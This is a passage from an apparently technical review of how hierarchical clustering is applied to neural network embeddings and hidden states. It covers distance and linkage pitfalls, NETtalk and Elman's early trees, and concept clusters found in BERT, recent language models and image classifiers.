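| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

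E5-large, a model trained specifically to produce text embeddings, has a high average cosine but no dominant coordinate. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower average cosine and a much more dominant coordinate. An analyst who looked only at average cosine would therefore wrongly conclude that E5-large has the more dominant coordinate. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) recommends a separate measure, IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread and ignores any offset.

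Parupudi then tested 19 similarity measures on labeled sentence pairs. In the nine models with the most dominant coordinates, cosine had an average rank correlation of only 0.324 with the labels. A measure that replaces each entry with its rank within the vector, so that a giant entry counts only as the largest, raised the correlation by 0.053. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine, as expected from the cat and kitten example. In the other ten models, no alternative gave a useful gain. The pooling method didn't explain why some models gained more than others, since mean-pooled models covered almost the whole range of gains. The tests didn't involve trees, but a clustering program starts from the same pairwise distances.

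The choice of distance doesn't always matter. Papadimitriou and Prince used rank-based distances for their vocabulary tables as a precaution, then repeated the tests of word meaning with cosine and Euclidean distance and got nearly identical results.

### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts an average vector from every item, so the cosine distances afterwards depend on which items went into the average. If a large background sample has the average (10, 10), subtracting it restores *a*, *b* and *c* exactly. If the analyst instead subtracts the average of just those three vectors, *a* ends up at a cosine distance of 0.34 from *c* and 1.82 from *b*, which still gives the wrong first merge. This happens because the original three didn't average to zero, so centring them on their own average moves the origin. Centring two different vectors on their own average always leaves them pointing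 in opposite directions.

Whitening goes further and rescales the centred vectors so that every direction has the same variance:

*z* = Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For the four words, this divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1. The cat is then 2 from both the kitten and the car, instead of 20 from the kitten and 2 from the car. This is a clear improvement because the irrelevant coordinate no longer dominates the distances.

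But suppose the first coordinate separates animals from vehicles and the second is noise, with vectors cat (10, 1), kitten (10, −1), car (−10, 1) and truck (−10, −1). Before whitening, the cat is 2 from the kitten and 20 from the car, so clustering with any linkage separates the animals from the vehicles. After whitening, both distances are 2 and no longer distinguish the two groups. Whitening amplifies every weak direction, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, many of these may be mostly noise.

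An extreme case arises easily when there are fewer items than dimensions and the analyst whitens the items using their own covariance, within the directions they span. The items then almost always end up exactly the same distance apart. Whitening ten class centroids with 768 entries each this way would give a tree with no information. The covariance should come from a far larger sample, such as many thousands of individual hidden states.

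*Compression Hacking* (2025) describes a milder repair, which subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions with the highest variance. It also tests shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler one and so limits how much the weak directions grow. In the nine models that Parupudi diagnosed as crowded, removing the top ten directions raised cosine's correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions did little to narrow the gap between cosine and the best alternative. In the ten well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions held signal. An analyst should therefore measure crowding first and apply a repair only if the vectors are crowded.

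It is also unclear whether the network needs the coordinates that these repairs suppress. Papadimitriou and Prince cite evidence that oversized dimensions have little effect on a model's behavior, but Parupudi cites a study in which removing outlier dimensions from BERT, an older language model, hurt its performance. Suppressing these coordinates might therefore produce a cleaner tree that leaves out something the network relies on.

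### Word frequency and spelling

Some clusters reflect word frequency. In Papadimitriou and Prince's models, the match between input embeddings and word meaning leveled off early in training, but the distances between embeddings kept moving closer to differences in frequency rank. Even among the thousand most common words, only the top hundred lost all trace of their random starting values, so a less common word's position in a tree may depend partly on those values. Papadimitriou and Prince caution that they could not fully separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical function, because common words are often grammatical ones such as "the" and "of".

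Frequency also affects vector length. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. Under Euclidean distance, two unrelated common words can therefore merge before two related rare ones, much as "digital" was closer to "cherry" than to "information". Cosine distance removes the effect of length, but not every effect of frequency. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), earlier work on BERT found that rare words occupy less diverse regions of the space, which distorts similarity measures.

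Clusters of input embeddings can reflect spelling as much as meaning. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 input embeddings of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, into 200 clusters using k-means, which produces a fixed number of groups and no tree. They set aside 74 clusters as uninteresting, 59 of them because they held only symbols and word parts. Other clusters reflected capitalization, endings such as "-ing", or part of speech.

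They also listed 67 clusters with a clear theme, such as clothing or body parts, so these vectors carry plenty of meaning. But spelling divides some of the themes. RoBERTa has separate entries for a word with and without a leading space, and "Michael" appears in one cluster of names with the space and in another without it. "Chocolate" and "chocolate" are in different clusters of colors and flavors. An analyst who looked up some animals with a leading space and others without one could get a split that reflected the spaces rather than the animals.

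The closest pairs at the bottom of a vocabulary tree are often forms of the same word. In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025), the nearest neighbors of "electricity" in a BERT model are "electrical", "electrified", "electrically" and "electrification". These words are similar in both meaning and spelling, so we can't tell from the grouping alone which similarity produced it.

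The best way to keep frequency and tokenization from influencing the branches is to cluster comparable items: whole words with the same capitalization, the same leading space and similar frequency. If that isn't possible, the analyst can label the leaves with frequency and token length and check whether the main branches follow them.

### The distance has to suit the linkage

Ward linkage assumes Euclidean geometry, but many people who work with embeddings want to use cosine. The two are compatible if every vector has length 1, because then

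|*x* − *y*|² = |*x*|² + |*y*|² − 2 *x* · *y* = 2(1 − cos)

The analyst can scale the vectors to length 1 and give the program their Euclidean distances, √(2(1 − cos)). Giving it 1 − cos as the Euclidean distance is a mistake, because 1 − cos is half the *squared* distance, and a program that squares its input will square it again.

Suppose that two vectors of length 1 point at 0 degrees, a third points at 60 degrees and a fourth at 128 degrees. The first two merge at height 0. The third can then join either that pair or the fourth vector, at these Ward heights:

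| Input | Third with the pair | Third with the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.155 | 1.118 |
| 1 − cos, treated as Euclidean | 0.577 | 0.625 |

The third vector joins the fourth when the input is correct, and the tree has two groups of two. With the wrong input, the third vector joins the first two instead, leaving the fourth alone.

Whether the mistake happens depends on the software. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* compares two R functions as they stood in 2011. `hclust` needed squared distances for its Ward option, so 1 − cos would have given the right merges for vectors of length 1. `agnes` took unsquared distances, so 1 − cos would have been wrong. Ordinary Euclidean distances can also produce a very different tree in a program that expects squared ones.

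Some published studies combine Ward linkage with cosine distance. In *Graph Learning Metallic Glass Discovery from Wikipedia*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Ward's rule to embeddings of 47 chemical elements, using 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance. Their tree puts gold near silver and zirconium near hafnium, as chemists would expect. Tight pairs like these would probably survive a change to the correct distance, but the upper branches might not.

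*Enhancement of Short Text Clustering by Iterative Classification* (2020) justifies using Ward linkage with cosine distance by saying that cosine closely approximates Euclidean distance for nearby points. This is not true of cosine distance in the form 1 − cos. Reducing the angle between two unit vectors from 10 degrees to 5 halves the Euclidean distance, from 0.174 to 0.087, but cuts 1 − cos to a quarter, from 0.0152 to 0.0038. Ward linkage gave by far the best results in the study's experiments, which is a good reason to use it for sorting short texts but a weaker reason to interpret the merge heights.

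Ward's method has also been deliberately extended to other distances. *Applicability and Interpretability of Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering With or Without Contiguity Constraints* (2019) explains how to define a cluster's spread from any table of dissimilarities, and *Manuscripts in Time and Space* (2018) cites work that extends the method to Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. An analyst can legitimately use these extensions if they say so, but the heights no longer measure squared Euclidean distance to a centroid.

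Complete linkage uses only the order of the distances, so 1 − cos, its square root and the angle all produce the same merges, at different heights. With average linkage, taking the square root can change the merges. Mikriukov and colleagues accordingly pair Ward linkage with Euclidean distance and suggest complete linkage for cosine.

If the data came from a tree, it might be better to cluster by dot product than by distance. *Hierarchical clustering with dot products recovers hidden tree structure* (Gray, Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a model in which each branch adds its own random changes to its parent's vector. The expected dot product of two items then depends only on the depth of their last common ancestor in the tree, while their squared distance also includes the changes each has accumulated since that ancestor.

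For example, suppose items A, B and C lie at depths 6, 12 and 5. A and B share an ancestor at depth 5, and C branched off earlier, at depth 4. The squared distance from A to B is 6 + 12 − 2 × 5 = 8, and from A to C it is 6 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 3, so clustering by Euclidean distance joins A with C. The dot products are 5 and 4, so clustering by dot product correctly joins A with B. Gray and colleagues recommend merging the clusters with the highest average dot product. This method has a weakness for language models, because a shared offset changes every dot product.

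### What to report

Another person can rebuild the tree if the analyst reports:

- the exact model and checkpoint, the layer, and whether the vectors are input embeddings, hidden states, output vectors or probe directions;
- the full list of items as the model received them, including capitals and leading spaces, with the sentences or images they came from;
- the pooling method and the number of examples behind each leaf;
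- every adjustment in order (scaling, centring, removal of directions, whitening) and the sample that supplied the average and the covariance;
- the formula for the distance, the linkage, the software version, and whether the program expected squared distances;
- the order of the items and the rule for breaking ties;
- the average cosine of random pairs, the mean-norm ratio and the share of variance in the largest coordinate, before and after any adjustment;
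- the frequency of each word, if the leaves are words.

Publishing the table of pairwise distances also helps, because anyone can then try a different linkage without running the network. A tree with 50 leaves needs only 1,225 distances.

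## What did the first trees of hidden units show?

In the mid-1980s, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. The standard version had 18,629 weights, too many to interpret one by one. According to Kolen's *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), the neural network researcher Stephen Hanson suggested clustering the hidden states instead.

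NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one, then moves along by one letter. For the word "phone", it should output an "f" sound at the "p" and nothing at the "h".

### Vowels by tongue, consonants by letter

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, trained a version of NETtalk with 80 hidden units on 16,000 dictionary words. It got 90 per cent of the phonemes (speech sounds) right on 1,000 new words. Each phoneme had its own output unit, so all pairs of phonemes were equally different in the output code.

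Rosenberg recorded the hidden states for the new words and averaged them for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out the cases where the network was wrong. He then clustered the 48 averages by correlation distance. The rule he describes is average linkage, though he calls it "centroid". Complete linkage gave similar results.

The top split separated vowels from consonants, with two exceptions. The vowel branch then divided by tongue position into front vowels, as in "Pete" and "bet", and back vowels, as in "lute" and "father". The central vowels split off from the back group. Further down, the branches divided by tongue height, separating the vowels in "Pete" and "bit" from the one in "bat", for example, and those in "lute" and "book" from the one in "father".

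The consonants followed a different principle. They split quickly into five to ten groups, most of which collected the sounds that one letter can stand for:

| Letter | Consonants on the branch |
|---|---|
| t | those in "test", "thin", "this", "chin" and "shin" |
| n | those in "net", "button" and "sing" |
| p | those in "pet" and "fin" |
| g | those in "guess" and "gin" |
| x | those in "excess" and "examine" |

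In NETtalk's tree, the "f" sound was next to "p", presumably because of words like "phone". A phonetician would put it next to "v", since the mouth makes those two sounds in nearly the same way.

Rosenberg then checked whether the network's mistakes followed the same groups. He counted how often it substituted each phoneme for each of the others, and clustered the phonemes by their error patterns. The network rarely confused consonants, apart from four pairs, so the consonant part of the tree had little structure. The vowels fell into three groups that roughly matched front, back and "not high". This is some evidence that the branches matter for behavior, but a common cause could produce both the branches and the errors.

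### The vowel map in the dictionary

Rosenberg found a plausible common cause when he went back to the dictionary and counted how English spells each vowel. These are some of the percentages:

| Vowel in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | 32.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| caught | 42.4 | 0 | 0 | 57.6 | 0 | 0 |
| boot | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0 |
| book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
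| beat | 0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |
| bit | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Vowels that the mouth forms in similar ways tend to be spelled with the same letters. The vowels in "boot" and "book" have almost the same row, and neither row has much in common with the one for the vowel in "beat". As far as Rosenberg knew, nobody had described this regularity before.

To compare the three sources of similarity, he reduced each to a few underlying factors for ten vowels and used them to predict textbook values for tongue position and height. The table shows the correlations between predicted and textbook values. The last column shows the correlation that random factors would typically reach, since *k* random predictors on average explain *k*/9 of the variance among ten items.

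| Similarities from | Factors | Position | Height | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Spelling | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Neither result for the errors was statistically significant, though both came close. Spelling predicted the tongue's front–back position about as well as the hidden units did, so the spelling patterns in the dictionary are enough to explain the front–back split. Spelling predicted height much less well, and Rosenberg suggests that height may depend on several letters at once.

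Rosenberg did not compare his tree with one from an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much training contributed to the height groups. The neighboring letters are in the network's input, and even random weights would pass on some of that information. Two vowels that occur in similar seven-letter windows will therefore have similar average hidden states in any network of this kind. The same goes for the top split, because English almost never spells these ten vowels with a consonant letter.

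### Do other networks give the same tree?

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) clustered 79 letter–sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced as "k", using Euclidean distance and complete linkage. They repeated this for three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies apart from some details. The shared hierarchy therefore didn't depend on the starting weights, though it could still be a product of the training data, which was the same for all three networks.

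Vowels and consonants again separated completely, but the lower branches were nearly the reverse of Rosenberg's, with vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. At least two of the analysts' choices could explain the reversal. The leaves were letter–sound pairs instead of phonemes, and the output units stood for features of articulation, such as "nasal" or "high", instead of whole phonemes.

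The feature code also weakens the evidence from the top split. Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, counted how many vowels and consonants each feature describes. "Tensed" applies to nine vowels and no consonants, while "unvoiced" applies to twelve consonants and one vowel. Only 8 of the 24 features he lists apply to both kinds of sound. Verschure concludes that the designers put the distinction in. He is right about this network, which had to produce very different outputs for vowels and consonants. His argument doesn't apply to Rosenberg's version with one unit per phoneme, where the distinction more likely comes from the spelling.

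*Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development* (Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz, 1989) describes a similar network built at Purdue University, also with 80 hidden units and a feature code. The researchers trained it on the English speech of first-grade children and, separately, on Spanish, and used complete linkage throughout. In both languages, the vowel letters formed their own cluster. The Spanish consonants grouped by type of sound, such as nasals or voiced velars, and the clusters were more distinct than in English. Spanish spelling is far more regular than English spelling, and the English transcripts also contained the children's speech errors.

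Tenorio and colleagues also drew trees during training, which the NETtalk papers hadn't done. After two passes through the Spanish text, "a", "e", "i" and "o" were together, but "u" and "y" were among the consonants. After four passes, "i" was among the consonants too. The vowel letters did not all form one cluster until the sixth pass. So training rearranged these hidden states, even if the output code largely determined where they ended up.

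### Elman's nouns and verbs

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network only to predict the next word in a stream of words. It was a *simple recurrent network*, which copies its hidden state after each word and feeds the copy back in with the next word. The hidden state therefore depends on the current word and the ones before it.

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. It filled templates such as "human, verb of eating, food" with random words of the right class. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and zeros elsewhere. Any two words were equally far apart, so these lists contained no information about grammar or meaning. The network went through the sentences six times as one unbroken sequence of about 27,500 words.

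Nobody can predict the exact next word in such a stream, so Elman compared the outputs with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, which shows that the network had learned a good deal about which words can follow which.

He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden state, a vector of 150 numbers, for every word. Averaging these gave one vector for each of the 29 words. The paper doesn't state which distance or linkage he used to cluster them, but the tree had these branches:

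- Verbs
  - with a required object
  - with an optional object
  - without an object
- Nouns
  - Animate
    - humans
    - animals, divided into large and small
  - Inanimate
    - breakable things
    - food
    - nouns that can be the subject of verbs like "move", as in "rock move"

Elman chose these names. In the templates, the "large animals", such as dragons and monsters, are the ones that smash fragile things and eat people. Nothing in the text refers to size, so "aggressors" would be an equally good label.

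Elman writes that the network has no access to the content of the categories, because it has no information about the world that the words describe. He quotes the psychologist Jay McClelland, who compared the task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio. Elman also calls the hierarchy "soft". Some classes lie far apart, but others share properties and have blurred boundaries, and a dendrogram shows a clean fork in both cases.

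### The word "zog"

Elman next invented a word, "zog", and gave it an input position unused in training. He generated 10,000 new sentences with "zog" wherever "man" could have appeared and ran them through the trained network without further learning. In the new tree, "zog" took the place that "man" had held among the words for humans.

Elman took this to show how a learner might use word order to guess what an unfamiliar word means. The training method changes an input weight only when its input is active, and the input for "zog" had always been zero, so its weights still had their random starting values. "Zog" therefore clustered with the humans only because of the trace of the preceding words in the hidden state.

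### Plate's objection

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce the word classes even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman reports the objection in a footnote. The reasoning is easier to follow if we leave out the function that squeezes each hidden unit's activation into the range from 0 to 1. The hidden state for a word *w* is then

*h* = *a*(*w*) + *B* *h*′

where *a*(*w*) is the word's own contribution, *h*′ is the previous hidden state and *B* is the matrix of weights that feeds it back in. Averaging over all the occurrences of *w* gives

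mean of *h* = *a*(*w*) + *B* *c*(*w*)

where *c*(*w*) is the average hidden state just before *w*.

In a network whose weights are all random, the contributions *a*(*w*) are about equally far apart for any two words. But "boy" and "girl" fill the same slots, so they follow the same words equally often and have nearly the same *c*(*w*). "Boy" and "sleep" follow different words, so their *c*(*w*) differ.

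Suppose, with invented numbers, that any two words' own contributions are 4 apart, and that the context terms of nouns and verbs are 3 apart, at right angles to the differences between the words' own contributions. Two nouns are then 4 apart, and a noun and a verb are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. Complete linkage would merge all the nouns at 4, all the verbs at 4, and the two groups at 5. The tree would separate nouns from verbs perfectly, even though the network had no training.

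The classes in such a tree are real, but they are regularities of the training text. Thornton (1994) argues more generally, in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, that Elman's kind of analysis mainly tells us about the statistics of the environment in which the network was trained.

### Clustering every occurrence

The footnote also proposes a test: clustering the single occurrences of words, or tokens, without averaging. Tokens of a word should always be closer to one another than to tokens of other words. Elman ran this test on all of his roughly 27,500 hidden states. The tree was too large to print, but he reports that it matched the first one, except that each of the 29 leaves branched further into the word's tokens. No token was in another word's branch.

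He printed part of the tree for "boy" and "girl". With some exceptions, tokens at the start of a sentence grouped together, as did tokens at the end, which grouped further by the words before them. The pattern was much the same for both words.

This passes the footnote's test and shows that averaging hadn't hidden overlap between words. But it doesn't address Plate's worry, which was about the classes. In the example above, suppose that the context terms of any one word's tokens differ by at most 3.5. Two tokens of "boy" are then at most 3.5 apart, while a token of "boy" and a token of "girl" are at least 4 apart. Every token is still grouped with its word, even though the weights are random. The upper branches can survive too, because each token's vector still includes the trace of the words before it.

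Kolen showed that something like this happens in practice. He gave random weights to a recurrent network with only two hidden units and ran it on letter strings from a small artificial grammar. Without training, the hidden states clustered by the last letter and then by the one before it. This happens because each input squeezes the whole range of previous states into a smaller region, so the latest letter has the largest effect and older ones fade. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already published a similar tree, made before training. The "boy" and "girl" branches are also grouped first by the current word and then by the preceding ones. Kolen didn't test Elman's sentences, and an untrained copy of Elman's network might have mixed up some tokens, but his result still makes the token test poor evidence of learning.

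Some of Elman's branches are easier to explain without learning than others. In the templates he lists, aggressive nouns appear only at the start of a sentence, while nouns for humans and small animals also appear at the end. The preceding words alone could therefore set the "large animals" apart, unless words like "dragon" also fill the ordinary animal slots. The verb branches are harder to explain this way, because verbs like "think" and verbs of perception like "smell" both follow human nouns and differ in whether an object comes next. To separate them, the network would have to learn something about what follows, which its good predictions also depend on.

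A more direct test would be to run every word through the trained network from the same previous hidden state. The context term would then be identical for all 29 words, so any remaining classes would have to come from the words' own input weights, which began as random numbers. "Zog" would probably no longer cluster with the human nouns, because training never changed its input weights.

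## Which categories have been found in recent vision and language models?

Elman's network learned from sentences that a program generated from a 29-word vocabulary. Qin, Wang and Lake (2024), in *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, repeated his kind of analysis on networks trained on real speech. Each of their three main training texts contains 210,000 to 240,000 words spoken to one young child. For comparison, they used a similar amount of Wikipedia text and 8.2 million words of speech to many children. They trained six networks on each text: a small and a large LSTM, which is a recurrent network like Elman's but with a better memory, and small and large versions of two kinds of transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

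One study clustered the embeddings of the six most frequent words in each of eight categories of early vocabulary, such as animals and clothing, by cosine distance. Animals, clothing, body parts and places formed visible branches. In a two-dimensional map of four word classes, nouns and verbs formed two large groups, while adjectives and adverbs overlapped more. The noun–verb division appeared in every combination of network and text.

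Plate's objection to Elman's averages doesn't apply here, because training produced the word classes in these vectors. The vectors are rows of the embedding table, which start as random numbers and never include a trace of the preceding words, so an untrained copy would show no word classes. It is less clear how well the branches fit the eight categories, because Qin and colleagues judged the trees by eye.

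They also tested whether the networks' behavior reflected the noun–verb distinction. Given a sentence with a gap, such as "we are going to __ here", a network had to tell whether a noun or a verb belonged in it. On the children's texts, the networks were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, while always answering "verb" would have scored 61 to 65 per cent. But the networks evidently still lacked much of the grammar that uses nouns and verbs. They picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair only 64 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and they did little better than guessing when a relative clause separated a subject from its verb.

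### A thousand clusters in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) built much larger trees than Elman's tree of single tokens, which was already too large to print. They used about 210,000 tokens of news text, close to the limit of what 400 gigabytes of memory can hold. They clustered each layer's hidden states with Ward linkage and squared Euclidean distance, then cut each tree into 1,000 clusters, after two standard methods for choosing the number had given unreliable results. They call the clusters "latent concepts" because nobody specified them beforehand.

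Three annotators read the words in 279 clusters from BERT's final layer, along with the sentences they came from, and found a meaningful relation in 243 clusters (87 per cent). They also judged whether 187 clusters still made sense after merging with their siblings, the clusters beside them in the tree, and found that 142 (76 per cent) did. For example, one cluster held decimals used as percentages, and its sibling held decimals used for sums of money. BERT's clusters also separated baseball players from soccer players, and land animals from sea animals and flying ones.

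The 87 per cent is easy to overrate because the annotators could accept any shared property and invent a label after reading the words. They produced 174 labels for 279 clusters. They didn't judge clusters from an untrained BERT, so we don't know how often people would find a relation that training had not produced. The sibling question is more valuable because it is one of the few direct checks in this literature on the tree itself, not just the groups at the cut.

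Dalvi and colleagues also ran a stricter, automatic comparison. A cluster counted as a match only if at least 90 per cent of its tokens had the same label in an existing scheme. These are some of the results for the final layer:

| Scheme | Matching clusters |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% |
| Capitalization | 23% |
| Semantic tags, such as "geopolitical entity" | 10% |
| Kinds of phrase the word combines with | 8.7% |
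| WordNet | 3.9% |
| First word of the sentence | 3.5% |

The part-of-speech scheme has separate tags for singular and plural nouns and for each verb form. Merging these tags into nine broad classes raised the share of matches from 30 to 50 per cent, so the clusters follow broad grammatical classes better than fine ones. The tags came from a classifier built on BERT, so the reference labels were not fully independent of the vectors.

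Some clusters reflect social stereotypes. One combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper", including occurrences in sentences that didn't indicate anyone's gender. Others grouped people's names by ethnic or national origin. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a system for assessing loan applications shouldn't rely on the origin of an applicant's name.

### Other language models and other layers

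In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the automatic comparison to seven 12-layer models, using 25,000 words in ten contexts each. The share of clusters that matched a known category, averaged over the layers, ranged from 44 to 52 per cent in five models, including two versions of BERT. It was 66 per cent in a multilingual BERT and 72 per cent in XLM-R, another multilingual model.

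The multilingual models matched more of the known categories, but many of the extra matches were with shared letter sequences and suffixes, so they don't show that these models have more human-like categories. A multilingual vocabulary covers many languages, so it splits words into smaller pieces, and words that share a piece start out with similar vectors. The multilingual models generally matched WordNet less often than the English ones did, but multilingual BERT had more part-of-speech clusters, with up to 39 per cent in its best layer against about 21 per cent for the uncased English BERT. Sajjad and colleagues suspect that harder training tasks push models to learn more grammar, but they didn't vary the difficulty on its own.

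Clusters changed from layer to layer in much the same way in six of the seven models. Those in the lower layers tended to share spelling or a WordNet category, while grammatical categories such as part of speech were strongest around layers 8 to 10. A word's WordNet category does not depend on the sentence, so it fits the embedding table well but fits less well once the blocks have added information from the context. This helps explain why only 3.9 per cent of BERT's final-layer clusters matched WordNet, whereas the averages over all layers ran from 11 to 21 per cent. The exception was ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer and whose clusters changed much less.

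Many of the unmatched clusters were mixtures. One contained countries and their adjectives, and another contained several forms of verbs with related meanings. A combination of three known categories could describe most of the unmatched clusters, but almost any group is easier to describe when the analyst can combine categories freely.

### From trees to a flat list of concepts

Later work studied models trained for a particular task. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) used the same Ward clustering on text from the task itself. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used the clusters to explain individual predictions, with a method called LACOAT. In the last layer, 87 per cent of BERT's clusters matched a single part of speech, compared with the 30 per cent Dalvi and colleagues had found. For sentiment, 78 per cent of clusters in BERT,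 95 per cent in RoBERTa and 67 per cent in the chat model Llama 2 contained only positive or only negative sentences.

Training for the task probably explains most of the jump from 30 to 87 per cent. A network trained to output parts of speech or sentiment must separate those classes by its last layer, so its clusters partly reproduce the labels that people gave it. The clusters are therefore useful for explaining the network's predictions, but they are weaker evidence of categories it formed by itself.

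To explain a prediction, LACOAT assigns new tokens to existing clusters using a simple classifier trained on the cluster labels. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), which uses LACOAT as a baseline, describes the procedure with 400 clusters and up to 20 occurrences of each word. Dalvi and colleagues had tried an easier method with BERT, assigning each token to the nearest centroid, but the assignments were poor because the clusters had irregular shapes.

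The main practical limit on hierarchical clustering is the memory needed for the table of distances. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree with a learned list of about 400 code vectors. An encoder transforms each hidden state, the method replaces the output with the nearest code vector, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the original hidden state from that vector alone. Training improves the reconstruction, so the codes come to represent common kinds of hidden state. The method groups tokens that share a code into one concept.

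Hierarchical clustering of hidden states from Qwen2.5, a language model with three billion parameters, took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens. It used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. The new method handled 500,000 tokens in nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes. *K*-means took seven minutes but needed 17.5 gigabytes.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the concepts affect the model's output. They took the vector a model uses to make its decision, removed the direction of the concept assigned to that vector, and measured the change in the model's confidence. The tasks were movie sentiment, toxic comments and news topics. Averaged over RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on all three tasks, the change was 0.26 for the new method and about 0.25 for both hierarchical clustering and *k*-means. The new method had a clearer lead on Llama 2, where all the changes were small (on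 movie reviews, for instance, 0.06 against 0.04 for hierarchical clustering).

These results show that the models use information in the removed directions. They don't show that the effect comes from the concept each cluster is named for, because a cluster's average also contains whatever most of the vectors have in common. They also give little reason to prefer hierarchical clustering to *k*-means, which did nearly as well.

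Three language models also acted as judges, ranking the methods by how well each one's concept words fitted the output of the model being studied. The new method had the best average rank in eight of 12 combinations of model and task, hierarchical clustering in three and *k*-means in one. The judges were given the correct label and the prediction, so a list of words typical of the topic would rank well even if the studied model did not rely on them. Agreement among the judges ranged from weak to fairly strong across the combinations.

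The new method also did better than sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. On movie reviews, removing the new method's concepts from a newer Qwen model changed the confidence by 0.30, while removing concepts based on each token's most active autoencoder feature changed it by 0.06. Using only one feature per token puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because it is designed to spread information over several.

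### Training labels and the tree of images

Image models allow a cleaner test of how training affects the tree, because the same photographs can be given different labels. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) compared two versions of InceptionV3, an image classifier that well predates the current generation of models. One version had learned the 1,000 narrow classes of the ImageNet photo collection, which include many breeds of dog, and the other had learned 308 broad classes, such as "dog".

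The researchers clustered the 2,048-number vectors from the network's last hidden layer. The tree for the narrow labels had no structure that they could name. The tree for the broad labels had three main branches: dogs, other natural things such as fish and mushrooms, and artificial things such as cars and buildings. None of the 308 labels was "natural" or "artificial", so the labels did not directly teach the network that division.

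People rated the similarity of all 7,140 pairs among 120 images. The broad-label network explained 57 per cent of the variance in their ratings, and the narrow-label network explained 38 per cent. A third network was trained first on the broad labels, then further with the narrow ones included. Its tree resembled the broad-label tree, but the network explained only 41 per cent of the variance, so a clear tree doesn't guarantee a close fit to human judgments. Peterson and colleagues also mention an earlier, comparable network that was trained only on narrow labels and matched the ratings about as well as their broad-label network.

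More recent measurements suggest that narrow labels do less harm to the hierarchy than the 2018 trees implied. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* compares 24 trained image models with untrained versions of three architectures. The items are pictures from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects, and the reference is a set of 20 human categories such as animal, tool and vehicle. The study clusters each model's final embeddings with Ward linkage and scores the clusters by *adjusted mutual information* (AMI):

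AMI(*U*, *V*) = (*I*(*U*, *V*) − E[*I*]) / (max(*H*(*U*), *H*(*V*)) − E[*I*])

Here *U* is the grouping into clusters and *V* is the grouping into human categories. *I* measures how much an object's cluster reveals about its category, E[*I*] is the value of *I* expected by chance, and *H* measures how varied a grouping is. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Models trained on ImageNet's narrow labels scored about as well as models trained by *contrastive learning*, which uses no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph, such as different crops, and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. The contrastive models scored far above the untrained ones, and further training with labels raised their scores only slightly.

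Another method that trains without labels, the *masked autoencoder*, learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. Its clusters matched the human categories poorly, even after further training with labels. The training objective therefore matters more here than whether labels are used. The supervised models in this study had learned much the same labels as the InceptionV3 network whose tree had no visible structure in 2018. That earlier result may be partly due to the choice of images or linkage, or to judging a large tree by eye.

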